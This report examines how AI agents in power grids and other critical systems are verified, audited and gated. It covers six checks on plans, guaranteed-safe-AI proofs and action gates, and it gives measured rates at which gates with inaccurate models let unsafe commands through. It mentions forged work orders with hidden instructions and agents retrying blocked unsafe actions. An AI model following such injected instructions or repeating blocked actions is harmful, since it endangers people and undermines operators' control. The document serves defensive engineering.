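# Verifying, Auditing and Trusting AI Agents in Safety-Critical Engineering: Mechanisms and Metrics

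## What an agent is and what engineering asks of it

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans, calls tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. A tool call is a request by the agent to outside software or equipment, such as a database, a calculation program or a switch. Engineers are trying agents in power grids, vehicles and robots, large computing centres and communication networks, where a wrong action can injure people or cause an outage. Operators in these fields already have strict rules about who may do what, within which limits and on what evidence. Anyone who wants to use an agent there has to show how it would meet those rules.

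Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. The label can cover both a program that calls one tool and a program that pursues an objective through many stages, although the two need quite different tests. The most important properties for safety are that the system takes many steps and that some of them have effects outside the computer.

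### The loop

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in the four fields above and describes a cycle that most of them share. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or calling a tool, and updates its memory with the result. It repeats this cycle until a stopping condition holds. The full sequence of observations, reasoning, tool calls and actions on one task is called a trajectory.

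In an invented example of this loop, a town draws 130 MW over two parallel lines. The main line, rated at 100 MW, carries 92 MW, and an older line carries the other 38 MW. A 40 MW local generator is idle. In the control room, an agent reads telemetry (live meter readings), runs a power-flow solver (software that computes the load on each line) and proposes switching actions to a human operator. A repair crew needs the older line out of service by 14:00.

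The agent observes the two flows and the crew's request. It reasons that opening the breakers at both ends of the older line would free it, and tests this with the solver. The solver returns 130 MW on the main line, which is 30 MW too much. The agent stores that result and tests a second plan, in which the generator runs at 35 MW before the breakers open. The solver now returns 95 MW (ignoring losses), and the agent proposes the plan to the operator.

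The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a close counterpart, GridDebugAgent, which diagnoses and repairs faults on a simulated network. In one run it disconnected a line, found excessive voltage at two junctions, lowered the generators' settings, ran the solver again and got no violations. GridDebugAgent treats any line above 100% of its rating as overloaded, so the first plan for the town, which loads a line to 130%, would fail its check too.

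Four steps are too coarse for deciding where checks should go, so Al-Refai and colleagues split the loop into ten stages. They offer these stages as an aid to analysis, not as a blueprint for building agents. The table applies the stages to the town's grid.

| Stage | What happens in the grid example | A mistake that can start there |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent reads 92 MW and 38 MW | A frozen meter keeps sending an old value |
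| Reasoning | It infers that the older line's load will move to the main line | It overlooks the move |
| Planning | It puts the generator first and the breakers second | It reverses the order |
| Tool use | It runs the solver | It enters the wrong generator output |
| Communication | It tells the operator, and any other agents, what it proposes | "Line 2" means a different line to the crew |
| Memory update | It records that the generator runs at 35 MW | It records this before the generator has started |
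| Validation | A check compares the plan with the 100 MW limit | The check uses a winter rating on a hot day |
| Action | The breakers open | One breaker sticks |
| Monitoring | The agent compares the new flow with the expected 95 MW | It stops looking once the breakers have opened |
| Audit log | The system records readings, solver runs and the approval | The record lacks the reading behind the plan |

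The reversed order in the planning row ends in the same state as the original order, with 95 MW on the main line. But if the breakers open first, the line carries 130 MW until the generator picks up its share. A test that checked only the final state would pass both orders.

### How one mistake becomes many

A model's wrong answer to a single question usually does no further damage unless somebody acts on it. Al-Refai and colleagues argue that agents are different because errors can build up from one round to the next, actions may be irreversible, and tools turn faulty reasoning into faulty action. They give no measurements to support this argument.

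Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, errors are independent, and nothing repairs them, a 50-step task (the maximum number of rounds for GridDebugAgent) has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of containing no errors. Roughly two runs in five would then contain at least one. Real agents can do better than this because feedback repairs some mistakes, as when the solver returned 130 MW and the agent changed its plan. They can also do worse, because a false entry in memory can corrupt every later step that uses it.

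Irreversibility is easy to miss in a simulator. GridDebugAgent, for example, has a tool for saving snapshots of its simulated network. On a real grid, an operator can reclose a breaker within seconds but cannot undo what happened to a hospital or factory while the power was off.

A chatbot can only name the wrong breaker, but an agent with tool access to the switchgear may open it. The solver offers only partial protection because it computes correct flows for whatever inputs it receives, including wrong ones. Limiting the agent to advice helps, but less than one might hope, because advice also shapes what operators do when time is short, as Al-Refai and colleagues point out.

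Most published grid agents remain in simulation or in an advisory role. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which presents an agent for studying new connections to the grid, describes language-model agents for power operations as being at an early stage. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) aims to assist operators by training a model to propose which lines to open during shutoffs meant to prevent wildfires, in a format that other software can easily parse and verify. *Grid-Agent* (2025) is slightly more automated. Its planner must answer only with a machine-readable list of tool calls, which goes straight to a second agent that executes them.

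The industry is still interested. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit are holding back wider use.

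### What a control room requires

The 100 MW rating is a hard constraint, a limit the agent must never cross, whatever it would gain. A plan that loads the line to 101 MW fails, however much fuel it saves. An average score could hide this failure, because it would let the fuel saving cancel out the violation. Where two sources give different limits for the same equipment, NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a reliability standard for the North American grid, requires operators to use the most limiting one.

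A storm or fault can remove other equipment and push a line over its limit, and operators then have a deadline to bring it back. For limits that protect a whole interconnected region, FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), from the US federal energy regulator, records a maximum excursion of 30 minutes or less, allowed only after such a loss and while operators are acting to end it. NERC also requires a fresh assessment of the system at least every 30 minutes. The town's line would have its own time limits, perhaps shorter. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the main Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a way to help operators decide faster in these moments. But Al-Refai and colleagues report that GAIA, a language model that advises grid dispatchers, could give correct recommendations late, or without enough urgency, in rare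 events.

Sensors also fail, often without any obvious sign. Suppose demand in the town rises to 140 MW, so that the main line carries 99 MW and the older line 41 MW, but the main line's meter has frozen at 92. The agent adds the two readings and gets 133 MW. With the generator at 35 MW, it expects 98 MW on the main line after the switching, which looks acceptable, but the real figure would be 105 MW. A careful design could catch the fault because flows on the two parallel lines normally rise together, and here only one reading has changed. NERC requires grid operators to report unplanned telemetry outages of 30 minutes or more, but they can report only the outages they notice.

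An agent must also plan for rare events. Once the older line is out and the generator is supplying 35 MW, a generator failure would put the full 130 MW on the main line. The plan therefore also needs an agreed list of customers to disconnect within minutes, even though the operator may never use it. It is hard to tell from ordinary days whether the agent will include this list. Most tests in the grid studies that Al-Refai and colleagues reviewed used standard test networks, selected simulation tasks or recorded disturbances, which do not fully capture cascading failures, corrupted telemetry or the loss of a tool halfway through a task.

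Irreversible actions need stricter permission than the rest. The agent can run the solver a thousand times without harm, but energising the older line while the crew is working on it could kill someone. An operator might therefore leave solver runs to the agent and have a person issue every command to energise a line.

Every claim about the agent also needs an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions within which the claim holds. The grid agent's envelope might require that both meters have reported within the last ten seconds, demand is between 60 and 140 MW, and no more than one line is out of service. Al-Refai and colleagues take a similar idea from ISO 21448, a vehicle safety standard under which developers define the conditions of use, detect when the system has left them and trigger a safe fallback. Outside its envelope, the grid agent should stop proposing plans and hand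 over to the operator or to a simple controller that engineers have already verified.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for the result. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires certified operators at the positions that control the bulk grid. Uncertified staff may perform reliability tasks at those positions only under direct supervision, and the certified operator keeps "ultimate responsibility". Although the rule concerns people rather than software, it would be odd to read it as giving an agent more freedom than uncertified staff. If the operator in the example is responsible for the switching plan, she needs enough time and information to refuse it.

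### Verification, validation, audit and trust

Verification means checking that something meets its specification. If the specification limits the main line to 100 MW, the agent's first plan fails verification because the solver returned 130 MW, and its second plan passes at 95 MW.

Validation means checking that the specification is what the users and the situation need. Suppose the agent turns the crew's request into the specification "zero power flow on the older line by 14:00", and finds a plan that opens the breaker at one end only. The flow drops to zero and the main line stays at 95 MW, so the plan passes verification. But the line is still connected at the other end and still live, and the crew needed a line that was safe to touch. No amount of solver work would reveal the mistake, because the solver answers the question in the specification. (The "validation" stage in the ten-stage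 workflow has a wider meaning, and covers checks of both kinds before an action.)

An audit examines records and behaviour to establish what happened and whether people and systems followed the rules. Even if the switching went smoothly and the main line never exceeded 95 MW, an auditor might find a breach. For example, the operator might have approved the plan at 13:50 using a reading from 13:20, when the operating envelope required readings no more than ten seconds old.

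*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's or organisation's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. An operator who has seen two hundred sound proposals and now approves the next one unread trusts the agent a great deal. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that reliance for a stated task under stated conditions. An agent with an excellent record on planned repairs may be trustworthy for planned repairs and nothing else, since two hundred sound repair proposals show little about what it would do in a storm. Its trustworthiness does not depend on whether operators like it or follow its advice.

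An integrity level is a grade in a safety standard that sets how strong the evidence must be, based on the harm a failure could cause. An agent that opens breakers would need a higher level than one that drafts shift reports. Some standards also attach numerical failure rates to each level.

### Five dimensions of trustworthiness

Al-Refai and colleagues group what engineers need to know about an agent under five headings. Safety means that the agent's actions stay within physical, legal and procedural limits, such as the 100 MW rating. Robustness means that it keeps behaving acceptably when a meter freezes or a tool fails. Transparency means that the operator can inspect the goals, tool calls and assumptions behind a plan before approving it. Accountability means that an investigator can later reconstruct the decision and establish who was responsible for what. Security, which in the survey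 includes privacy, means protection against leaks, unauthorised access and manipulation, such as a forged maintenance request with hidden instructions to open a breaker.

Under each heading they ask which hazard matters, what in the workflow prevents or corrects it, and what evidence supports the claim. They ask these questions about the whole workflow, not just the language model. That seems right for the grid example, where the same model is far less dangerous if separate software blocks every plan above 100 MW than if the model commands the breakers directly.

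A system can do well on one property and badly on another. Al-Refai and colleagues rated the main designs by judgement rather than measurement. Agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls, as GridDebugAgent does, received high ratings for transparency, medium for robustness, and low for safety, accountability and security. These agents produce traces that are easy to read, but they mostly rely on the tools and systems around them to enforce limits.

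## Checking plans, calculations and code before use

The plans, calculations and code an agent produces are often far easier to verify than the agent itself. Nobody can yet prove that an agent built on a language model will behave safely in general, because there is no complete specification of safe behaviour to check it against, and the same request can lead to different behaviour on different runs. A switching plan for the town, however, fits on a few lines, and a solver can compute its effect on the main line almost at once.

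In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the proof passed Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Mathematicians who trust Lean and agree that the formal statement matches the conjecture can accept the proof without trusting the AI system, even if it produced many wrong proofs first.

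An agent can produce a correct output and still behave unacceptably along the way. A thousand failed attempts on live switchgear would be a disaster even if the last one worked. An agent could also produce a faultless plan while reading files it had no permission to open, and a checker that receives only the plan would not detect this. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who work with coding agents need to look beyond outputs for similar reasons. It calls for "process-level verification", which checks whether the agent's planning and tool use were appropriate, and "epistemic verification", which checks whether the agent represents its own uncertainty accurately. It is a vision paper and offers no tested method for either.

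### Six checks on one switching plan

There are six ways to check an agent's plans, calculations and code, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. Each relies on at least one assumption that it cannot confirm.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Format and parameters | The commands are well formed, name real equipment and use values in range | The agent picked the right equipment and values |
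| Preconditions | The required earlier steps have happened | The list of required steps is complete |
| Recomputation by a trusted solver | The numbers follow from the inputs | The inputs match the real grid |
| Simulation of the planned action | The plan respects the limits in every case simulated | The simulator covers the physics and the cases that matter |
| Model checking | No state that the model can reach breaks a rule | The model includes everything that can happen |
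| Machine-checked proof | The theorem follows from its assumptions | The theorem is the one people need |

Suppose the agent submits its plan for the town as a list of commands: run the generator at 35 MW, open the breaker at one end of the older line, open the breaker at the other end, and release the line to the crew. A format and parameter check confirms that the commands and both breakers exist and that 35 MW is within the generator's 40 MW capacity. It would stop an order for 350 MW, but not an order to open a breaker that exists but is on the wrong line.

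Precondition checks test whether the earlier steps that a step depends on have been done. *PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026) describes the failure that these checks are meant to catch. If an agent runs the power-flow solver without first updating the network model, the solver reports success even though it solved the wrong network. In the town, an agent that started the generator in its model but forgot to take the older line out of service would get about 67 MW on the main line. That would be correct if both lines were in service, but the true flow is 95 MW, so the main line would look much safer than it is.

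PowerDAG, which automates studies of local distribution networks, has a rule for most of its tools listing the other tools that must run first. If any of these has not run, the supervisor blocks the call, leaves the data unchanged and reports what is missing to the agent. With only two tools, A and B, there are six possible workflows: neither tool, A alone, B alone, both with no dependency between them, A then B, and B then A. A rule that B needs A first cuts these to three. The reduction is much larger with PowerDAG's 108 tools, though 14 of them have no rule.

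GPT-5.5 completed 77.3% of 150 test queries using a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. Adding the supervisor raised this to 96.0%, and adding worked examples from experts as well raised it to 98.0%. With the same additions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rose from 36.0% to 80.7% and then to 90.7%. But the rule, as Badmus and Pandey define it, checks only whether the required tools have run at some earlier point. An agent that solved the network, then changed a load and read the old voltages, would still pass. A stricter rule would compare the time of the last solve with the time of the last change.

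Recomputation takes the arithmetic away from the language model. For a real network this means solving an equation at every junction, or "bus". As *Grid-Agent* sets it out, the active power entering the network at bus i must satisfy

P_i = V_i Σ_j V_j [G_ij cos(δ_i − δ_j) + B_ij sin(δ_i − δ_j)]

where V and δ are the size and angle of the voltage at each bus, and G and B describe the lines between them. A matching equation covers reactive power, which supports voltage. The solver adjusts the voltages until both sides agree everywhere. Finding those voltages takes work, but confirming them only requires putting them back into the equations, so a second program can check the first one cheaply.

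Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence of a correct result when both use the same software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* compares its own agent with another, X-GridAgent, on a standard 39-bus test network. Both agents use the open-source package Pandapower, and both calculate a power loss of about 43.64 MW. The match suggests that both used the package correctly, but an error in the package or the network data would affect both results.

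Simulating the planned action can also show how it unfolds over time and what happens if something goes wrong. In the proposed order, the main line carries about 67 MW once the generator is running and 95 MW once the first breaker opens. The reverse order causes a temporary overload, which a simulator that computes the flows after every command will also catch if it is configured to reject plans with temporary overloads.

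Power engineers also check whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one component, a test known as N-1. The town's plan fails this test once the older line is out, because a generator failure would put all 130 MW on the main line. Losing the main line would leave at most 40 MW of generation for 130 MW of demand, and the generator would probably shut down too. The operator could wait until demand falls below 100 MW, but that fixes only the first problem. Or she could go ahead with at least 30 MW of customers ready for disconnection and accept the risk of a blackout while the crew works. The operator has to make that choice, but the solver can show that the grid fails the test even before the older line is taken out, because with the generator idle, losing that line would also put 130 MW on the main line.

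All of these figures describe power flows after they have settled. In the seconds after a component fails, voltage and frequency can swing far enough to trip other equipment, and a steady-state solver does not compute these swings. *AgentiGrid* (2026) notes that early grid agents covered only steady-state studies and that agents for dynamic studies have recently started to appear.

A model checker is a program that explores every state a simplified model can reach, rather than selected cases, and looks for one that breaks a rule. A very small model of the repair records whether each of the two breakers is open, whether the generator is running, and whether the crew is on the line. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 states. The two rules are that the main line stays at or below 100 MW and that the crew works only when both breakers are open. Ten of the 16 states break at least one rule. The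 agent's plan starts in one of the other six and stays within those six throughout.

The check passed only because the model assumes that the generator never fails. If the model allows the generator to stop at any moment, the checker will return a short counterexample in which both breakers are open, the crew is at work, the generator stops and the main line carries 130 MW. Large systems are also difficult to check because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 50 breakers alone give about 10^15. Practical model checkers use shortcuts to avoid visiting each state separately, but engineers still have to simplify large systems heavily, and any simplification can remove a hazard from the model.

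A machine-checked proof can cover infinitely many cases. For the town, somebody might prove in Lean that, with the older line out, the main line carries at most 100 MW whenever demand minus generation is at most 100 MW. The proof would cover every possible demand, but it would ignore losses. If the town needs 99 MW from the main line and 2 MW is lost as heat on the way, 101 MW enters the line at the far end, which exceeds its limit even though the proof is valid.

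The same checks apply to the code that agents write. MathWorks' *You Would Not Trust a Human Without Evidence* argues that code which compiles, runs and passes a narrow test may still violate the assumptions of the system around it. The company sells simulation software, so it has an interest in this argument, but its warning about tests is sound. An agent that writes both a program and its test can make the same mistake in both. If an agent's script for the town uses the main line's winter rating as its limit in July, the agent's test may well expect the winter rating too. The test has to be based on the requirement, and preferably written by somebody else.

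### What the grid agents' own tests show

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GAIA*, trained a language model on 160,000 examples to answer questions about power dispatch (deciding which generators run, and how hard) directly, without a solver. Later projects mostly abandoned this approach. GPT-4 graded the model's answers. On dispatch, the largest version of GAIA scored 5.859 for factual accuracy and 9.750 for safety, while the least accurate of the eight models compared scored 4.575 and 9.736. The safety scores are so close that they probably don't reflect whether a dispatch keeps the lines within their limits. Using one model to grade another has its own problems, and here a power-flow calculation could have tested many of the answers instead.

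In most of the newer systems, the model chooses the tools and the tools produce the numbers. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) instructs its agents never to fabricate solver outputs and traces each number in a reply to a stored tool result. Argonne National Laboratory, where the three work, describes this as the defence against hallucination, meaning output that looks right but is not. *Grid-Mind*, a different system despite the similar name, adds a final step that compares the reply with the tool results. In its latest run, it passed 49 of 56 self-correction scenarios. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) report in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* that their own product, Grid Studio, scored higher and ran faster than every other system they tried on 519 power-system tasks. Grid Studio also takes every reported number from established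 solvers.

When conventional software does the arithmetic instead of the language model, success rates on routine requests are very high. Jin and colleagues tested six language models, including small ones, on optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits. All six succeeded every time on a standard 118-bus network. Wen and Chen (2025), in *X-GridAgent*, ran 11 queries 30 times each, and all 330 answers were correct when checked against conventionally computed solutions. One query doubled all the loads on a network, which left the solver unable to find a solution, and the agent correctly reported that it had no reliable figures to give. However, repeating the same 11 queries shows how reliably the agent handles them but provides little evidence of how it would handle others.

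A sample session in the GridMind paper shows why somebody also has to read the solver's output. The solver reported that it had converged, and GridMind's own quality check rated the convergence "Good", but the same output listed 4,242 MW of load and only 3,868.4 MW of generation, a gap of 373.6 MW. According to the paper's design, a mismatch above 0.0001 "per unit" (0.01 MW on the usual scale) should trigger a recovery procedure. The agent mentioned the gap in its reply and suggested possible causes. The cause may well be harmless. The session log lists 53 generators and the paper's description of the network lists 54, so the total may omit one. But an operator would need to know the cause before using the result.

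Contingency analysis, which applies the N-1 test across a network, is harder to score. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for their contingency agent, so they asked each of the six models for the five most critical lines on the 118-bus network. Five models returned the same list, with a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line, and it reported a worst overload of 165%. The majority's agreement is some evidence that their list is right, but an ordinary script could have calculated the definite answer once someone had specified the network, the ratings and the scoring rule.

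In X-GridAgent, Wen and Chen also studied the 118-bus network with Pandapower, and their queries included the loss of lines 6, 7 and 171, three of the lines on GridMind's critical list. They found low voltages but no overloads. The two teams may have used different line ratings, generator settings or numbering, and both sets of results may be correct for the question each team asked. But an operator who received both reports would not know whether the network had an overload problem.

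Scores fall on longer tasks. In *PowerChain*, the forerunner of PowerDAG, Badmus, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran 30 held-out distribution-network tasks five times each. Three experts had agreed on the correct workflow for every task. With ten worked examples in its instructions, GPT-5 reached the correct numerical result in 93% of runs overall and 80% of runs on the hard tasks. Qwen3 8B, a small open model that a utility could run on its own computers, did so in 37% of runs overall and in none on the hard tasks.

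PowerChain's subtitle calls it "a verifiable agentic AI system", but its verifier only runs the workflow and accepts it if the tools return no errors. This check misses a solver working on the wrong network, a problem that the later PowerDAG tries to fix. The 93% figure comes from comparing results with the experts' answers afterwards, and a utility with a new task has no such answers.

*Grid-Agent* goes further towards action than the others, since its plans change the network to remove overloads and bad voltages. It applies each plan to a simulated copy, runs the power flow again and undoes the plan if the network's state has not improved. The test cases had up to 29 simultaneous violations, on networks of up to 69 buses. Four of six language models solved every case, and the two smallest solved 63% and 44%. Grid-Agent's published procedure checks for violations after each action, but at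 that point it uses the result only to stop early if none remain. A plan could therefore succeed even if it causes an overload before reaching a good final state.

Some of the agent's remedies would also be unavailable to a control-room operator with minutes to act. For example, the agent may place batteries at buses of its choice, which is a reasonable option for a planner. The paper is presented as an exploration and describes no N-1 check.

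| System and source | Task and test networks | Main result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Cheng and colleagues | Dispatch questions without a solver; training simulations of 14 to 118 buses | 5.859 for accuracy on dispatch | Its answers against a power-flow calculation |
| GridMind, Jin and colleagues | Optimal power flow and contingencies; 118 buses | 100% on optimal power flow | Contingency rankings against a reference |
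| X-GridAgent, Wen and Chen | 11 queries; 39 to about 2,000 buses | 100% of 330 runs | Dynamic and transient behaviour |
| PowerChain, Badmus and colleagues | 30 tasks on real distribution data | 93% with GPT-5 | Silent failures where no expert answer exists |
| PowerDAG, Badmus and Pandey | 150 queries on four Vermont networks | 98.0% with GPT-5.5 | Tasks outside its ten known families |
| *Grid-Agent* | Removing violations; up to 69 buses | 100% for four of six models | Comparison with conventional optimisers; networks of thousands of buses |

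### The specification gap

Each check above tests only the requirement it was given. The specification gap is the difference between that requirement and what people actually need. The crew that asked for a dead line, for example, got one with zero flow that was still live from one end. The same gap exists when a solver runs with the wrong rating, or when a Lean proof establishes a statement slightly different from the one the mathematicians intended. Stronger verification does not narrow the gap, and it may make people less inclined to look for it.

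Communication networks offer a well-developed example because engineers have spent years on "intent-based networking", in which an operator states a goal and software works out the settings. *Hey, Lumi! Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Network Management* (Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues, 2021) describes a campus operator who says "Inspect traffic for the dorm". The system, LUMI, picks out the important parts of the sentence, such as the place and the action, and writes them as a statement in Nile, a formal language designed to read almost like English. The operator confirms or corrects the statement, and LUMI learns from the corrections. It compiles the statement into network commands only after this check.

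The confirmation step is the main safeguard against a translation that differs from what the operator meant. "The dorm" might mean one building or all of them, and might or might not include the guest wireless network. Later checks cannot recover the intended meaning. In the LUMI user study, 88.5% of participants said they would use the system, either alone or alongside ordinary configuration commands. This shows that people liked it, but not how often they would notice a wrong translation before pressing "confirm".

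The software that controls a network can still carry out a correct formal request incorrectly. *Intender* (Kim, Ujcich and Tian, 2023) tests for this by generating many sequences of requests and network changes, feeding them to the software, and looking for cases where the network's behaviour no longer matches the requests the software has accepted. This kind of testing can expose faults in the step from formal request to working network, but it cannot show whether the request matches what the operator wanted.

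The control room could borrow both ideas. Before any solver runs, the operator and the crew could read the agent's formal request as a plain sentence, such as "older line open at both ends and earthed by 14:00, main line at or below 100 MW throughout". A fixed template should produce that sentence from the formal request, because the language model might describe what the operator wanted even if the request contained something else. The crew needs to see the sentence because they are the ones who know that "out of service" has to mean safe to touch.

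### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from single plans to whole AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems in high-stakes settings should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Their argument has roughly four premises.

1. Testing is not enough where a failure could be catastrophic, because tests sample situations and the dangerous one may lie outside the sample.
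2. People, with help from AI, can build a world model, meaning a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
3. They can also write a safety specification, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
4. A verifier can then produce a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Where certainty is out of reach, it may prove a limit on the probability of harm.

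If all four hold, an operator could rely on a system whose inner workings nobody understands, much as mathematicians can rely on the Hirsch proof. This assurance is relative to the world model, so it depends on how accurate that model is.

The second premise attracts the most criticism, while the first is the least controversial, at least in safety engineering. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that the physical world is too complicated and our measurements of it too poor for us to rely much on proofs about it. For example, no model of the town's grid would include every loose connection or every decision by a tired technician.

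Supporters reply that an incomplete model can still be useful if it is cautious. Suppose the world model for the repair allows demand to be anything from 124 to 136 MW. With the generator at 35 MW, the main line could carry up to 101 MW, so the verifier rejects the plan. With the generator at its full 40 MW, the line would carry at most 96 MW, so the plan passes without anyone having to predict demand exactly. The system can also watch for readings that fall outside the model and hand over to a simpler controller when they occur.

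This is a good answer for uncertainties that somebody has thought of, but a much weaker one for omissions. If the model leaves out generator failure, a wider range for demand will not protect the town from it. Monitoring helps only when an unexpected problem appears in the readings, and the readings from a meter frozen at 92 MW look normal. Supporters could fairly respond that conventional engineering has the same problem, and that a written model at least lets outsiders search for what is missing.

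The third premise faces a similar objection, since nobody knows how to write "cause no serious harm" as mathematics. The usual reply is to start with narrow tasks, for which engineers already write limits. This works well for an agent that only outputs a list of breaker commands, but less well if the agent can also talk to the operator, because the world model then has to cover how people respond to what they read. The original proposal is meant for much more capable and general systems, and the argument gets weaker as systems become more like that.

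As for the fourth premise, directly verifying a large neural network is still infeasible for most properties people care about. Verifying each output is more practical, and AI's new skill at formal proof helps most here, because an untrusted system can write the proof and a small trusted program can check it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. There is less reason to expect this of the world models and specifications, which depend on measurements of real equipment and on agreement among the people who would live with the consequences.

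## Limiting what an agent can do while it runs

An agent that controls breakers directly can depart from a switching plan after the plan has been checked. It might skip a step, act on an old reading, or follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a work order. The strongest designs therefore let the agent propose actions but give it no means of carrying them out. A separate component, called an action gate, holds the credentials for the equipment and permits or blocks each proposal.

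The main advantage is that nobody has to understand the agent to limit it. An arithmetic slip, a false memory and a forged instruction all reach the gate as proposed commands, and the gate can check each command's likely effect. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if the agent were "an untrusted service account". Al-Refai and colleagues compared the main designs and rated only this kind high for safety, but they warn that it adds complexity and may restrict flexible tool use.

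*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) proves that such a gate on a power grid never releases a command that takes the grid outside its stated limits, provided that every request passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the gate's model predicts the next state exactly. Good wiring and access control can largely meet the first two conditions. The third is much harder to meet, because no model of a real grid is exact.

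### One command through the gate

Suppose the generator in the town is running at 35 MW, and the agent proposes to open the breaker at the north end of the older line.

| Stage | What the gate checks or does | What would block the command |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request comes from the switching agent, in a session that the operator opened | The session expired at noon |
| Permission | This agent may request breaker openings today | The agent may only run the solver |
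| Target | The breaker belongs to the older line | The identifier belongs to the main line |
| Preconditions | The operator has approved, both meters are fresh, and the predicted flow is at most 100 MW | The generator has reached only 20 MW, so the main line would carry 110 MW |
| Decision | The gate releases the command once | Any earlier check has failed or returned no answer |
| Record | The request, readings, decision and reason go into a log that resists tampering | The log is unavailable |

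Rafy reduces the central part of this to one formula:

G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] × 1[f(x, a) ∈ S]

Here x is the current state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f predicts the state after the action, and S is the set of states within all limits. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the gate releases a command only when both statements are true. Otherwise it blocks the command, lists the limits the action would break, and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

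Rafy tested the gate on a simulated 14-bus network, with a random command generator in place of a language model. In 500 trials that imitated attacks, the generator produced 421 unsafe actions. A format check let through all 421, a filter for suspicious wording let through 210, and the gate let through none. This last result was almost guaranteed, because the gate blocked actions using the same power-flow model that defined which ones were unsafe.

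Rafy therefore also tested the gate with an inaccurate model. When actual loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.63% of the unsafe actions. When the lines' true ratings were 20% below the recorded ones, it accepted 30.09% of them. If the town's main line could really carry only 80 MW, the gate would still release the 95 MW plan.

Conditions can also change between the check and the action. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 computing operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, while another program changed the data at the worst moment. Checking the conditions and then making the change in a separate step led to unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. Checking the conditions within the same database operation as the change prevented all the unsafe results.

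The gate also has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. One version blocked an action whenever the record it targeted had changed, which stopped 80% of the actions that followed harmless changes. A second version rechecked only the written safety conditions and stopped none of these actions, but it missed all five hazards that the conditions left out, such as an approval that had since expired. A control room would probably need the second approach, because readings change every few seconds and a gate that cancelled commands after any change might never let a breaker open.

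The gate should get its facts from the equipment, not from the agent. When Zheng and colleagues let the gate use a version number copied from the agent's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes because some models wrote down the wrong number. The town's gate should likewise read the generator's meter instead of relying on the agent's report that the generator is running.

Agents are also less likely to repeat a blocked action when they get a clear explanation. Small language models retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when told only that the data had changed, and after 1.6% when the gate returned the failed condition and the current value.

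### Permissions, tokens and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. During the repair, the town's agent might read both meters, run the solver, and request three commands: set the generator, open the north breaker, and open the south breaker. It could not request a command for the main line. This limits the damage from a mistake, whatever its cause, but the three permitted commands can still overload the main line if they come in the wrong order.

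Under zero trust, as Al-Refai and colleagues describe it, no agent, tool or dataset gets access merely because it is inside the organisation's network. The system checks identity and context on every request. An agent that logged in properly at 9:00 would still have to show at 13:45 that it is allowed to open a particular breaker.

A signed delegation token is one way to show that an operator authorised an agent's action. A token might allow the switching agent to request one opening of each breaker on the older line between 13:30 and 14:00. The operator signs it with a private key, and the gate verifies the signature with the matching public key. If the agent changes "older line" to "main line", the signature no longer matches. Al-Refai and colleagues describe Agent Delegation Tokens as an addition to X.509 certificates, the digital files that already link public keys to identities on the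 internet. A valid token proves who authorised an action, but the action may still be dangerous under current conditions, so the gate also needs the power-flow check.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a gate for a physics laboratory's equipment that traps charged atoms. The gate inspects a model's control script, simulates it and compares it with the operator's limits before issuing an authorisation token. In adversarial tests, the gate rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including excesses that built up over repeated loops. It does not enforce limits that the operator forgot to set, such as a cap on the combined power of several channels driving one beam.

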